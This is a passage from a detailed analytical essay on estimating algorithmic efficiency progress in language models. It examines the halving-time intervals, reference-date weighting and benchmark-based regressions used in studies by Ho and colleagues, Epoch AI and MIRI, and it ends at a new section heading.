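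At least one other number changed without explanation. In March, the form that replaces parameters and data with total compute had a prediction error above 0.72, by far the worst of all the forms. In December its error is about 0.055, not far above the preferred form's 0.048, although Ho and colleagues still describe it as far worse than all the others. Corrected records, corrected code or both could explain the change. Ho and colleagues have other reasons for rejecting this form, including its implausibly short halving times, but its poor fit is no longer a strong reason.

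The case for the preferred form has also weakened slightly. In March its error was almost identical to that of the best-fitting form, but in December it was about 0.048, compared with 0.042 for the best-fitting form. Ho and colleagues still prefer it, partly because it gives a single rate of progress. That is reasonable for a study meant to produce a single number, but it makes the interval for that form alone harder to defend as a measure of the full uncertainty.

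### When progress may be near zero

Halving times are convenient when progress is clearly positive, but they are misleading when it might be zero or negative. The halving time in months is 12 divided by the number of halvings per year. At 0.1 halvings per year, it is 120 months. At −0.1, where the compute needed is slowly rising, it is −120 months. The two rates are almost the same, but their halving times are 240 months apart. At a rate of zero, the halving time is infinite.

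The March confidence interval on the halving time for models other than transformers, −30.6 to 34.8 months, does not make sense if read literally. It includes zero, which would mean infinitely fast progress, and excludes an infinite halving time, which would mean no progress.

Five invented fits show how this happens:

| Fit | Halvings per year | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.4 | −30 |
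| B | 0.2 | 60 |
| C | 1.0 | 12 |
| D | 1.5 | 8 |
| E | 3.0 | 4 |

Ranking the fits by rate puts C in the middle, with a halving time of 12 months. Ranking them by halving time gives the order A, E, D, C, B, which puts D in the middle, with 8 months. This order places A, the fit with negative progress, at the fast end beside E, the fit with the fastest progress, and so shifts the median towards faster progress. Taking percentiles of the yearly rate and then converting them to halving times would avoid the problem. When every fit is positive, the two rankings are the reverse of each other, so both methods give essentially the same interval.

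In December the interval for non-transformer models became −11.7 to 8.0 months, now at the 90% level. It is narrower, but because the confidence level also changed, the estimate isn't necessarily more precise. Some fits below the upper limit have negative doubling times, which mean that efficiency fell, so the limit doesn't show that efficiency almost certainly doubled at least every 8 months.

The check that counts all tokens processed, and assumes one pass where the number of passes is unknown, has the same problem. Its December median is 1.7 months, which would mean more than 100-fold progress a year. But its 95% interval is −7.3 to 20.2 months, so the fit can't rule out decline, and Ho and colleagues conclude that it shows no statistically significant improvement. Quoting the median alone would therefore overstate the evidence for rapid progress.

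### What none of the intervals cover

Resampling can only reuse the models already in the dataset. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of how reliable language models are when the wording or format of a prompt changes, warns that its own bootstrap intervals don't cover a different sample of models or datasets. Models released after 2023 are outside Ho and colleagues' sample. Their interval of 2 to 22 months covers the average pace over the period they studied, so the pace in 2026 could lie outside it even if the interval is correct.

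Resampling also copies any errors in the records. If a model's dataset size is recorded incorrectly, every draw that includes the model has the same error.

The main estimates, pooled or not, all define training data as the size of the dataset. Separate checks use other definitions, and their December medians range from 1.7 to 5.8 months. Epoch AI reports that small changes to the fitting procedure could reverse the finding that most progress came from better use of data, although the overall result for compute was much more stable.

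All the equations in the pool treat algorithmic progress as a function of publication date, so two developers who publish on the same day get the same efficiency, apart from random error. The selection bias that Whitfill describes follows from this assumption and could push the estimated rate either way. Pooling can't reveal such a bias, because all the equations could be wrong in the same direction.

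## Which period an estimate describes

The 8-month halving time mainly describes progress around 2018 and early 2019. It looks more recent because its newest models date from 2023 and Ho and colleagues published it in March 2024. By December 2026, the centre of the period it describes was about eight years old. Most of that delay comes from averaging over time to fit a trend line, and very little from slow publication.

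### How the delays add up

The reference date of an estimated rate is the average date of the progress it measures, with each year weighted by how much it affects the estimate. This date is usually earlier than any date given alongside the estimate.

Some of the delay occurs before researchers have any data. Developers settle most of a model's design before they train it, and Ho and colleagues note that the leading systems train for months. Outsiders rarely know the training dates, so researchers use the date of publication or release. If the delay between design and release were the same for every model, the estimated rate would be correct but would describe a period a few months earlier than the release dates suggest. If the delay grew from three months to nine over a twelve-year window, eleven and a half years of progress would seem to take twelve, and the estimated rate would be about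 4% too low.

The gap is longer for models built on older ones. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* draws most of its data from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts models, and dates each model by when it was uploaded. On that leaderboard, 211 base models appear in 770 entries, and each entry uses its base model's training-data figure. If someone trains a 2023 model a little further and uploads the result in 2025, the new data point is dated 2025, but its pretraining methods are from 2023.

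The later delays are easier to measure. The table below follows each of two estimates from its reference date to a paper that used it. One is the 8.4-month halving time, which Tadepalli used in October 2026. The other is a 60-fold yearly reduction in compute from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Barnett cited that estimate in August 2026.

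| Delay | 8.4-month halving time | 60-fold yearly reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Reference date to end of data | 5 to 5½ years | 10 months |
| End of data to publication | about 3 months | 3 months |
| Publication to use | 2 years 7 months | 8 months |
| Total | about 8 years | 1 year 9 months |

Tadepalli's result could depend heavily on the age of the efficiency estimate he uses. In his simulations, AI research becomes self-accelerating in 85% of the fifth of cases with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

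*From AGI to ASI* (2026) relies on estimates from 2024 and 2025, and recommends consulting the current literature for up-to-date figures. But a new publication can still describe an old period. The study Gundlach and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, covers progress between 2012 and 2023.

### How much each year counts in a trend line

A simple case shows why the reference date is so early. Suppose a researcher plots efficiency, measured in halvings of the compute needed, against release date, and the models are evenly spaced over the data window. Let u be the fraction of the window that has passed, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and let y(u) be efficiency at that point. The least-squares line through the data has the slope

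slope = 12 ∫₀¹ (u − ½) y(u) du

in halvings per window. Models after the midpoint enter with a positive sign and models before it with a negative sign, and those furthest from the midpoint count most. The 12 is one divided by the variance of evenly spaced dates.

Efficiency at any date is the sum of all the progress made before it. Progress made at date u therefore raises the efficiency of every later model and of no earlier one. To find how much it affects the slope, add up the multipliers of all the later models:

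w(u) = 12 ∫ᵤ¹ (s − ½) ds = 6u(1 − u)

These weights add up to 1 over the window, so the slope is a weighted average of the rates of progress at different times. The weight is highest in the middle and falls to zero at both ends. Progress just before the end affects hardly any models in the dataset, and progress just after the start affects nearly all of them, so neither creates much contrast between earlier and later models. Since the weights are symmetrical, the reference date is the midpoint of the window.

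The last fraction f of the window has a total weight of 3f² − 2f³. If 2012 and 2023 both count in full, the window is twelve years long and its midpoint is the start of 2018. The last year then has 2.0% of the weight, the last three years have 15.6%, and the middle six have 69%. If progress had become twice as fast at the start of 2023, the estimated rate would have been only 2% higher.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al.) gives a real example of this averaging, though its scores track the capability of leading models instead of algorithmic efficiency. A single line fitted to the scores over the whole period rises by 0.55 units a year. A fit that allows one change of slope rises by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 after it. The single figure is therefore too high for the earlier part and about a fifth too low for the later one.

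### Uneven data and rising compute

Real datasets are not evenly spaced. Ho and colleagues describe their data as relatively sparse before 2017, which moves the reference date later than the start of 2018. In general, the weight at a given date is

w = (share of models before it) × (share after it) × (gap between the average dates of the two groups) / (variance of all the dates)

Two invented distributions show the size of the shift. If a quarter of the models came from 2012 to 2016 and the rest from 2017 to 2023, evenly spaced within each period, the reference date would be about May 2018. If only a tenth came from the earlier period, the reference date would be the start of 2019. The average release date moves further, to the start of 2019 in the first case and late 2019 in the second. The reference date moves less because the few early models are far from the rest and strongly influence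 the slope. Even in the second case, the last year has a weight of only 3.4%.

A regression that includes compute can estimate the effect of time only from models that depart from the trend in compute. A small model from 2023 therefore counts as late, and an unusually large one from 2019 as early. If the logarithm of compute rises steadily, with random departures from the trend, the weights are on average the same as in the regression without compute.

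The weights change if compute grows unevenly. A jump in compute lowers the weight of the years around it, because the regression attributes some of those years' algorithmic progress to scale. Ho and colleagues depict such a jump around 2018 and 2019, close to their own reference date. If compute growth instead accelerates towards the end of the window, the last year can even have a negative weight. Faster algorithmic progress in that year would then lower the estimated rate, because the regression would attribute too much of the improvement to compute.

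### The cost of a later reference date

A shorter window has a later reference date but gives a less precise estimate. The table assumes evenly spaced data, the same number of models per year and the same scatter among them.

| Window | Reference date before end of data | Weight of last 12 months | Standard error compared with 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 years | 6 years | 2% | 1 |
| 6 years | 3 years | 7% | 2.8 |
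| 3 years | 18 months | 26% | 8 |
| 2 years | 12 months | 50% | 15 |
| 1 year | 6 months | 100% | 42 |

The March 2024 interval for the preferred form of the equation, 4.5 to 14.3 months, is equivalent to 0.8 to 2.7 halvings a year. An interval eight times as wide around the same central estimate would run from a steep decline in efficiency to a gain of several hundredfold a year. An estimate from a three-year window with equally sparse data would therefore be useless.

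Ho and colleagues estimated separate rates for the periods before and after certain years, but the latest cutoff they tried was 2020. Their most recent rate therefore covers 2020 to 2023 and has a reference date around the start of 2022, nearly five years before December 2026.

This trade-off is less severe in newer datasets because developers now release many more models. The "Secret Sauce" study has 809 models from two and a half years, while the earlier regression had about 231 usable models from twelve years. Many of the 809 share a base model, however, so they add less precision than 809 independent models would.

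### The rate and the level of efficiency

The level of efficiency is the total compute saved compared with using a base year's methods. The level fitted for the end of the window can be more current than the fitted rate.

Suppose the halving time was 8 months for eleven years and then fell to 4 months in the twelfth. The compute needed would have halved 19.5 times. A trend line fitted to evenly spaced data would give a halving time of 7.8 months, missing nearly all of the change in pace. The line would end at 18.2 halvings, understating the total gain by a factor of about 2.4. That error is modest compared with a gain of about 700,000-fold, but it would grow quickly if someone extrapolated the line. After one more year with a 4-month halving time, the line would understate the gain by a factor of 6.6.

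The best-known estimate of the total gain is 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, which Ho and colleagues call a naive extrapolation. They compounded the average rate over those years and did not measure efficiency in 2023 separately, so the estimate is no more current than the rate.

In *Rosetta Stone*, Ho and colleagues measure the level more directly by giving each model its own score for algorithmic quality after subtracting the effect of compute. The score of a model released in August 2025 describes the methods used in that model. This doesn't require progress to have been constant, but it does require compute to have the same effect as in the Llama models of 2023 and 2024. If compute affects newer or larger models differently, the level will be wrong even for a recent model.

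### The ages of the main estimates

The centres in this table are approximate. Each is calculated from the weights above if researchers fitted a trend, or is the midpoint of the period if they compared its start with its end.

| Estimate | Data window | Approximate centre | Published | Age of centre in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, text prediction | 2012 to 2023 | mid-2018 to early 2019 | March 2024, revised December 2024 | about 8 years |
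| Gundlach and colleagues, experiments | 2012 to 2023 | start of 2018 | November 2025 | about 9 years |
| Gundlach, training competition | 2019 to 2026 | late 2022 | 2026 | about 4 years |
| *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* | October 2022 to March 2025 | January 2024 | February 2026 | about 3 years |
| Ho and colleagues, *Rosetta Stone* | roughly 2023 to late 2025 | mid-2024 | late 2025 | about 2½ years |
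| MIRI, catch-up progress | March 2023 to September 2025 | November 2024 | December 2025 | about 2 years |

The training competition is the NanoGPT speedrun, in which people try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight Nvidia chips. It started from a 2024 reproduction of GPT-2. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach uses the roughly 30-fold saving since that starting point as a proxy for progress on such models between 2019 and 2026. This works out at about 1.6 times a year with the training data held constant. Comparing two endpoints weights every year equally, so the last of the seven years gets 14% of the weight, compared with under 6% in a trend line. The estimate is still centred on the middle of the period. Gundlach notes that progress in the competition has recently sped up, but a seven-year average largely obscures this.

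The "Secret Sauce" study divides its models into three periods and finds that efficiency rose 7.5-fold between the first, which ended in September 2023, and the third, which began in July 2024. Efficiency in the second period was already 7.8 times its first-period level, so the main estimate shows no progress after that, although it is too uncertain to rule some out. A separate fit to 122 models from major developers does show a continuing rise, from 1.5 times the first-period level in the second period to 2.2 times in the third, but neither gain is statistically significant. The study's data run to March 2025 but exclude reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and were the main new kind of model in the last months of the window.

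MIRI's estimate has the latest centre because many of the periods it covers are short. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* averages the rates for nine levels of ability, and the period for each level starts when a model first reaches it. GPT-4 was the first to reach the four lowest levels, in March 2023, but models first reached the other five between July 2024 and February 2025. Four of the nine periods are shorter than nine months. Weighting the midpoints of the periods as Scher does gives a centre around November 2024, about five months later than the middle of the whole window.

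Barnett's range of 3 to 60 times a year therefore combines estimates whose reference dates are about six years apart. The studies also define progress differently, so the range is not a confidence interval for the pace at any one time. Epoch AI's best guess of about 10 times a year, published in February 2026, is not in the table because it is a judgement based on several studies and has no data window of its own.

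### Epoch AI's trends page

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated on 5 November 2026, no longer shows a rate of algorithmic progress, so there is no underlying study or data period to report. Epoch AI listed algorithmic improvements among the dashboard's contents at launch. The introduction still mentions software efficiency as a driver of progress, but the figures now cover capabilities, training compute, data centres and chips. Epoch AI doesn't explain the omission on the page.

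Epoch AI does not appear to have replaced the figure elsewhere. Its list of work on the subject, *AI software progress*, runs to September 2026 and includes no estimate of the rate newer than the best guess from February.

The most current related figure on the dashboard is for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The highest score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. The midpoint of this trend is around October 2025, later than any centre in the table, but the trend includes the effect of larger training runs. Epoch AI also reports that the training compute of leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, a period centred on mid-2023. Subtracting the effect of that growth from the rise in the index would combine rates from periods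 centred more than two years apart.

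## Estimates from models released since 2022

Two studies estimate algorithmic progress from about two and a half years of recent models, instead of the twelve years in the 2024 regression. Their reference dates are therefore five or six years later, but their results are more sensitive to scatter among models and to errors in the estimated effect of compute. Their main results are equivalent to the compute needed for a given level of performance falling by factors of about 6 and 3.5 a year. But changing the method or the sample produces estimates below 3 and above 10 from each dataset.

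### One scale for many benchmarks

To get around the rapid saturation of single benchmarks, Ho and colleagues combined 38 of them into one capability index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Epoch AI now uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index. Their equation for the score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. GPT-4, for example, has an estimated capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 one of 2.65. On an invented benchmark with D = 2 and α = 2, the equation predicts 31% for GPT-4 and 79% for GPT-5.

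Ho and colleagues chose the values that best reproduce 1,324 scores from 179 models. These scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, so the method relies on overlaps. If two models took different benchmarks but a third model took both, the third model's scores show how the benchmarks compare. Ho and colleagues therefore dropped models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They also had to fix the scale, because the equation fits equally well if every capability and difficulty shifts by the same amount. They gave WinoGrande, a benchmark of commonsense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

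The equation includes neither dates nor compute, so it has no built-in trend in capability. The resulting trend is fairly robust to the choice of benchmarks. When Ho and colleagues refitted the index 100 times, leaving out a random selection of benchmarks each time, the median rise was 0.54 units a year, against 0.55 with all of them. In 95% of the refits, the rise was between 0.43 and 0.64.

### From capability to efficiency

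The next step relates each model's capability to its training compute F:

C = k ln F + b

Here k is the effect of compute, and b is the model's algorithmic quality. If an old model and a new one have the same capability, then k ln F₁ + b₁ = k ln F₂ + b₂, so F₁/F₂ = exp((b₂ − b₁)/k). If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k).

Averaged over the three Llama families, k is 0.168. With that slope and unchanged methods, going from GPT-4's capability to GPT-5's would take about 500 times more compute. Ho and colleagues then looked at models that set a capability record when released, leaving out distilled models. Among these, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the annual efficiency factor is exp(0.297/0.168) = exp(1.77), or about 6. This is equivalent to a halving time of 4.7 months.

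The answer depends heavily on which family supplies k:

| Family used for k | k | Δb per year | Annual factor | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 | 7 to 50 |

As in the simplified regression, a lower effect of compute, k, raises the estimate in two ways. If capability rises by G a year and ln F rises by g, then Δb = G − kg, and the logarithm of the annual factor is Δb/k, or G/k − g. Lowering k increases Δb and also reduces the number it is divided by. The table implies that the training compute of these record-setting models grew five- or sixfold a year. At that rate, lowering k by 10% from 0.168 would raise the annual factor from about 6 to between 8 and 9.

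Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result, but kept it because they had no strong reason to exclude it. Llama 3.1 is also the newest of the three families. Its factor of 20 may be the most relevant to the present if extra compute helps newer models less, but it is the least reliable estimate if the low slope is due to chance, since the family has only four models.

The estimate also depends on which models are included. Ho and colleagues repeated the calculation for models that had the highest b when they were released, whether or not they were the most capable. On this frontier of algorithmic quality, the annual factor was about 9, with estimates from 3 to 40. Errors in the compute data are a particular concern here, because underestimating a model's compute makes the model more likely to count as a record.

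An appendix tries several other methods on essentially the same data:

| Method | Annual factor | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from Llama families, capability records | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Same, with distilled models and a Qwen family added | 5 | 2 to 40 |
| k from Llama families, algorithmic-quality records | 9 | 3 to 40 |
| k from all models, capability records | 2.7 | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| k from all models, algorithmic-quality records | 3.5 | 2.6 to 4.8 |
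| Regression on compute and date | 20 | 7 to 40 |
| Direct comparison of similarly capable models | 10 | 2 to 400 |

The narrowest range, 2.6 to 4.8, comes from a method with a known bias. The method fits one line to all the models without accounting for their dates, so it attributes some of the gains from better algorithms to compute. Its k of 0.22 is therefore probably too high, which makes the estimated efficiency gain too low. Using more models narrows the range but doesn't remove the bias.

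The regression includes the release date to avoid this bias, and its estimate is about seven times as high as the lowest in the table. The regression has to separate the effects of two variables that rose together, and Ho and colleagues consider it a check on their main method, not a replacement.

### What a shorter window costs

The main analysis uses data from 2023 onwards. Ho and colleagues also tried adding about 100 older benchmark scores from a handful of models going back to 2019. The next table compares these two windows with the data after the change of slope in April 2024. The last column is calculated from their trends, assuming that k is 0.168 throughout and that training compute grew fivefold a year.

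| Data | Capability units per year | 95% interval | Implied annual efficiency factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 0.42 | 0.37 to 0.46 | 2.4 |
| 2023 to 2025 | 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.67 | 5.3 |
| After April 2024 | 0.69 | not reported | 12 |

Adding the older data makes the interval less than half as wide but lowers the estimate by almost a quarter. The two intervals barely overlap. The more precise estimate describes a longer period, over which progress was apparently slower.

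Small differences in the capability trend become large differences in efficiency. Under the same assumptions, the interval for 2023 to 2025 converts to an annual efficiency factor of 2.9 to 11. Uncertainty in k widens the range to between 1 and 50. A few more model families, each trained at several sizes with the same methods, would therefore narrow this range more than additional models of the usual kind.

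### A regression on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used one benchmark and many more models. Their equation is

ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β_c log₁₀ C + δ_t + ν_j + ε

where y is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, adjusted for guessing, and C is its training compute. The left-hand side, the log-odds, spreads out scores near 0 and 100%. The period effect δ_t is common to all models released in the same period, and the developer effect ν_j is common to all models from the same developer. The remainder, ε, is specific to each model.

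Without developer effects in the regression, a change in the mix of developers could look like general progress. Microsoft's models, for example, used compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers, so if Microsoft released a larger share of the models in later periods, average efficiency would rise even if nobody's methods improved.

A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by 0.789. Between the first period (October 2022 to September 2023) and the third (July 2024 to March 2025), the log-odds at a given level of compute rose by 0.692. Better methods therefore had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.692/0.789) = 10^0.877, which gives the 7.5-fold saving.

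Mertens and colleagues don't convert this to an annual rate, but the dates allow a rough calculation. The midpoints of the two periods, 1 April 2023 and mid-November 2024, are 19.5 months apart. This gives 7.5^(12/19.5), or about 3.5 times a year. The calculation assumes that models were spread evenly within each period. If the average model in the first period came out three months after the midpoint, the rate would be 4.3 times a year.

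The same calculation can be applied to their results for smaller samples:

| Sample | Log-odds per tenfold compute | Gain from first to third period | Compute saving | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 809 models | 0.789 | 0.692 | 7.5-fold | 3.5 |
| 122 from major developers | 0.885 | 0.307 | 2.2-fold | 1.6 |
| The 61 of these with less compute | 1.096 | 0.257 | 1.7-fold | 1.4 |
| The 61 of these with more compute | 0.467 | 0.799 | 51-fold | 11 |

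The gains in the second and third rows are not statistically significant. The 51-fold saving is significant, but it depends on an unusually low estimate for the effect of compute. With the full sample's slope of 0.789, the same gain in log-odds would be a 10-fold saving. Dividing by the effect of compute causes the same problem here as in the capability index, even though this sample has far more models.

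It also makes the main result less certain. The 95% interval for the full sample's slope is roughly 0.41 to 1.17. If the gain were exactly 0.692, those slopes would give savings of 47-fold and 4-fold, respectively.

Efficiency also differs more between individual models than methods improved over the whole window. Even after accounting for developer, period and compute, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency among the major developers were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. This scatter makes the timing of progress hard to measure, which may be why the regression shows no progress after the second period.

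### Work published since February 2026

Later papers mostly reuse existing figures. *From AGI to ASI*, from June, quotes the estimate of 6-fold annual progress for modern models but uses 3-fold in its projection. It multiplies annual factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms, then rounds the result down to 10-fold annual growth in effective compute. Using 6 for algorithms would give about 22-fold growth.

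*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026) takes the effect of compute from 2025 work on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores rise by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural log of compute, or 4.5 points per doubling. At that rate, the recent rise of 14 points a year is equivalent to a roughly 9-fold annual increase in effective compute. Algorithms would account for less than that if training compute also grew. The paper lists as a weakness the assumption that better algorithms save the same proportion of compute at every scale.

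In October, Tadepalli pooled four estimates of algorithmic progress to get a factor of 2.5 a year, with a range of about 1.5 to 7.5. He didn't use either of the two recent studies described above. The estimate he considers most relevant is a decline by a factor of about 3.2 a year in the compute needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. That estimate is useful for his question about automated research, but it doesn't measure training compute.

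Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide the newest data in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, where they estimate how high models can score with a given amount of pretraining compute. For each of six tests, they fitted a curve that 98% of models should fall below, then checked whether it still held for later models. Unlike the other studies, they don't give an annual rate, but if the curve rose over time, it would mean that models needed less compute to reach the same score.

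On four of the tests, including MMLU-Pro, the curve stayed fairly stable between mid-2024 and March 2025. Zhang and colleagues then evaluated about 2,400 more open-weight models, released between April 2024 and March 2026. The old curves still marked the upper limit of performance on most tests, but the curve for the hardest problems in the mathematics benchmark MATH rose, mainly for models with the most compute.

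This check could miss moderate progress. The share of models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%, but a 2-point fall, to 96%, would mean that twice as many models exceeded the curve as expected. The MMLU-Pro result is consistent with the regression on 809 models, which showed no measurable progress after early 2024. However, the two studies share much of their data, so neither independently confirms the other.

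Progress looks much faster when the number of parameters is held fixed. Between the earliest and latest dates in the data, the attainable score for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro and from 3% to 94% on the hard MATH problems. But developers can train a model of that size on more text, which uses more compute, so this doesn't show how much of the gain came from better algorithms.

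### Faster progress or different measures

Higher recent estimates could mean that progress has sped up since the period covered by the 2024 regression, which gave an estimate of about threefold a year. The estimates could also be higher because the newer studies measure performance by benchmark scores, while that regression used text prediction.

The best evidence for a speed-up is that the capability trend nearly doubled in April 2024, because the same measure is used before and after. Under the same compute assumptions as before, this implies that efficiency gains rose from about 1.6x a year to 12x. The size of this jump is very uncertain, since a higher k would reduce it and a change in compute growth could too.

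Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found that progress sped up on three of four capability metrics around the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. This might be because developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on such tasks, but there was only about a year of earlier data to compare against.

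In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho notes that capabilities improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute. He also cites an estimate that early reasoning models brought a roughly 10-fold efficiency gain on benchmarks such as GPQA and MATH. His best guess for algorithmic progress is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, and he thinks progress may have sped up in recent years.

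Reasoning models also make the figures harder to compare. Outsiders have little data on how much compute goes into the later training of these models, which also use extra compute when they answer. A study that counts their higher scores but leaves out some of their training compute overstates algorithmic progress. Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models because their data didn't include the compute used in answering.

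This result suggests that recent data alone do not produce a high estimate. Without reasoning models, progress between 2023 and late 2024 was about 3.5-fold a year, close to the 2.8-fold implied by the older 8-month halving time. The rate also depends on the subject. On MATH, the saving between the first and third periods is 11-fold instead of 7.5-fold, or about 4.4-fold a year.

Estimates can depend as much on the method as on the period studied. Those from the capability index range from 2.7 to 20 times a year for essentially the same models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reports a median of 16 times a year and a weighted average of 60 from a single set of fitted trends. The older regression's interval, 1.5 to 64 times a year, includes all of these figures, so their differences don't show that the rate has changed.

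Two other explanations, distillation and tuning to benchmarks, seem less important. Adding distilled models to the capability-index analysis changes its result only from 6 to 5. Ho and colleagues also tested whether developers had tuned their models to popular benchmarks. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on benchmarks for which AI companies publish results than on others. This difference is equivalent to about two months of recent progress and was not statistically significant.

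The evidence favours a real acceleration in capabilities, especially in mathematics and other areas where developers use reinforcement learning. The evidence for an acceleration in efficiency is weaker, because some of the compute behind the improvement is missing from the data and the results for MMLU-Pro show no similar speed-up. Testing recent models with known training compute on the text collections used in the 2024 regression would give a more direct comparison, but neither recent study does this.

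## How one new model can change the estimate

The simplest way to estimate algorithmic progress doesn't require an equation linking compute to ability. A researcher picks a level of ability, such as a score of 40 on a capability index, and lists the models that reach it in order of release. The first model starts the efficiency frontier, and a later one joins only if it used less training compute than every earlier model on the list. The researcher then plots the frontier models' compute on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line. The slope of that line is the estimated rate of progress.

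In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho calls this the "lines on a graph" approach and warns that each line usually has only a handful of points. The method can reflect a new model within weeks, while the twelve-year regression gives its whole final year a weight of about 2%. But this sensitivity also makes the line more vulnerable to errors and flukes.

### Twelve lines from one dataset

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is the best-known use of the method. In it, Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on the Intelligence Index, published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The index was then an average of ten benchmarks. The main analysis leaves out models whose compute estimates are very uncertain. Scher also recalculated each of the longer lines after removing one frontier model at a time and replacing it with other models where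 they qualified. The last column shows the slowest and fastest results.

| Score level | Frontier models | Period | Annual factor | With one model removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | Mar 2023 to Aug 2025 | 16 | 9 to 22 |
| 10 | 3 | Mar 2023 to Apr 2024 | 70 | 1.2 to 10 million |
| 15 | 6 | Mar 2023 to Jul 2025 | 11 | 8 to 13 |
| 20 | 8 | Mar 2023 to Jul 2025 | 9 | 8 to 33 |
| 25 | 7 | Jul 2024 to Jul 2025 | 210 | 50 to 320 |
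| 30 | 5 | Dec 2024 to Sep 2025 | 17 | 14 to 26 |
| 35 | 5 | Jan to Sep 2025 | 26 | 21 to 9,500 |
| 40 | 6 | Jan to Sep 2025 | 16 | 9 to 17,000 |
| 45 | 6 | Feb to Sep 2025 | 30,000 | 3,300 to 210,000 |
| 50 | 2 | Aug to Sep 2025 | 2 | – |
| 55 | 2 | Aug to Sep 2025 | 11 | – |
| 60 | 2 | Aug to Sep 2025 | 6 | – |

The median of the twelve lines is 16 times a year. The higher figure, 57 (which Scher rounds to 60), comes from a weighted average of the factors' logarithms. Scher chose the weights by judgement, favouring levels with more frontier models and giving no weight to levels of 50 and above. Level 45 has 12% of the weight but accounts for 30% of the weighted sum of logarithms, and without it the figure would be about 25. Averaging the factors instead of their logarithms would give about 3,600.

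Scher's overall view, which also draws on other studies, is 20 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

In *Rosetta Stone*, Ho and colleagues used nearly the same method, but only as a check, because they considered it unreliable. Scher objects that their preferred method depends on just 12 Llama models, while the simple lines draw on more data. The dataset is larger, but only three of the 67 models that reach level 10 affect the slope.

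### The pull of the first and last models

Let t be a model's release date in years and c the base-10 logarithm of its training compute. The least-squares slope is

b = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)cᵢ / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where t̄ is the average date, and the annual efficiency factor is 10^(−b). As in the longer trend lines, the models furthest from the average date count most. With five evenly spaced models, correcting the last one's compute to half the recorded figure multiplies the annual factor by 2^(0.8/T), where T is the length of the record in years:

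| Length of record | Effect on the annual factor |
|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.3 times higher |
| 12 months | 1.7 times higher |
| 6 months | 3 times higher |
| 3 months | 9 times higher |
| 1 month | about 780 times higher |

A twofold error in a compute estimate is therefore tolerable when the record covers two years, but it makes the estimate of progress useless when the record covers only one month. The highest levels of ability always have the shortest records, because models have only just reached them. At level 50, Scher had two models released five weeks apart, and the second used about 7% less compute than the first. If the second had used half the recorded amount, the estimated fall in compute would have been about 2,400-fold a year instead of twofold.

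A new model can have a similar effect. Suppose a third model had reached level 60 three months after the second, using a fifth as much compute. The rate for that level would have risen from 6 times a year to about 130.

The first model on a line affects the slope as much as the last, and it is on the frontier however inefficient it is. New information about an old model can therefore change the estimate too. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from November 2022, scored 8.3 on the index but had no compute estimate, so the level-5 line starts with GPT-4 in March 2023. If OpenAI disclosed the older model's compute, the line would start earlier, and its slope would probably be gentler if the figure was well below GPT-4's.

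Underestimating a model's compute can also create a false record. Overestimates don't cancel out these errors, because they usually just keep a model off the frontier. Early versions of Scher's analysis estimated progress at about 200 times a year because of a few wrong entries, including those for two small models, Qwen-3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B. Scher corrected the entries by hand, but smaller errors in the same direction would be harder to notice.

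Each line also stops at the last record, so it leaves out any later period without progress. No model improved on the level-10 record between April 2024 and the end of the data in September 2025, and the level-10 line excludes those 17 months. Including them would reduce the estimated fall in compute from 70 times a year to about 6.

### The argument over Grok 3 and Llama 3.1

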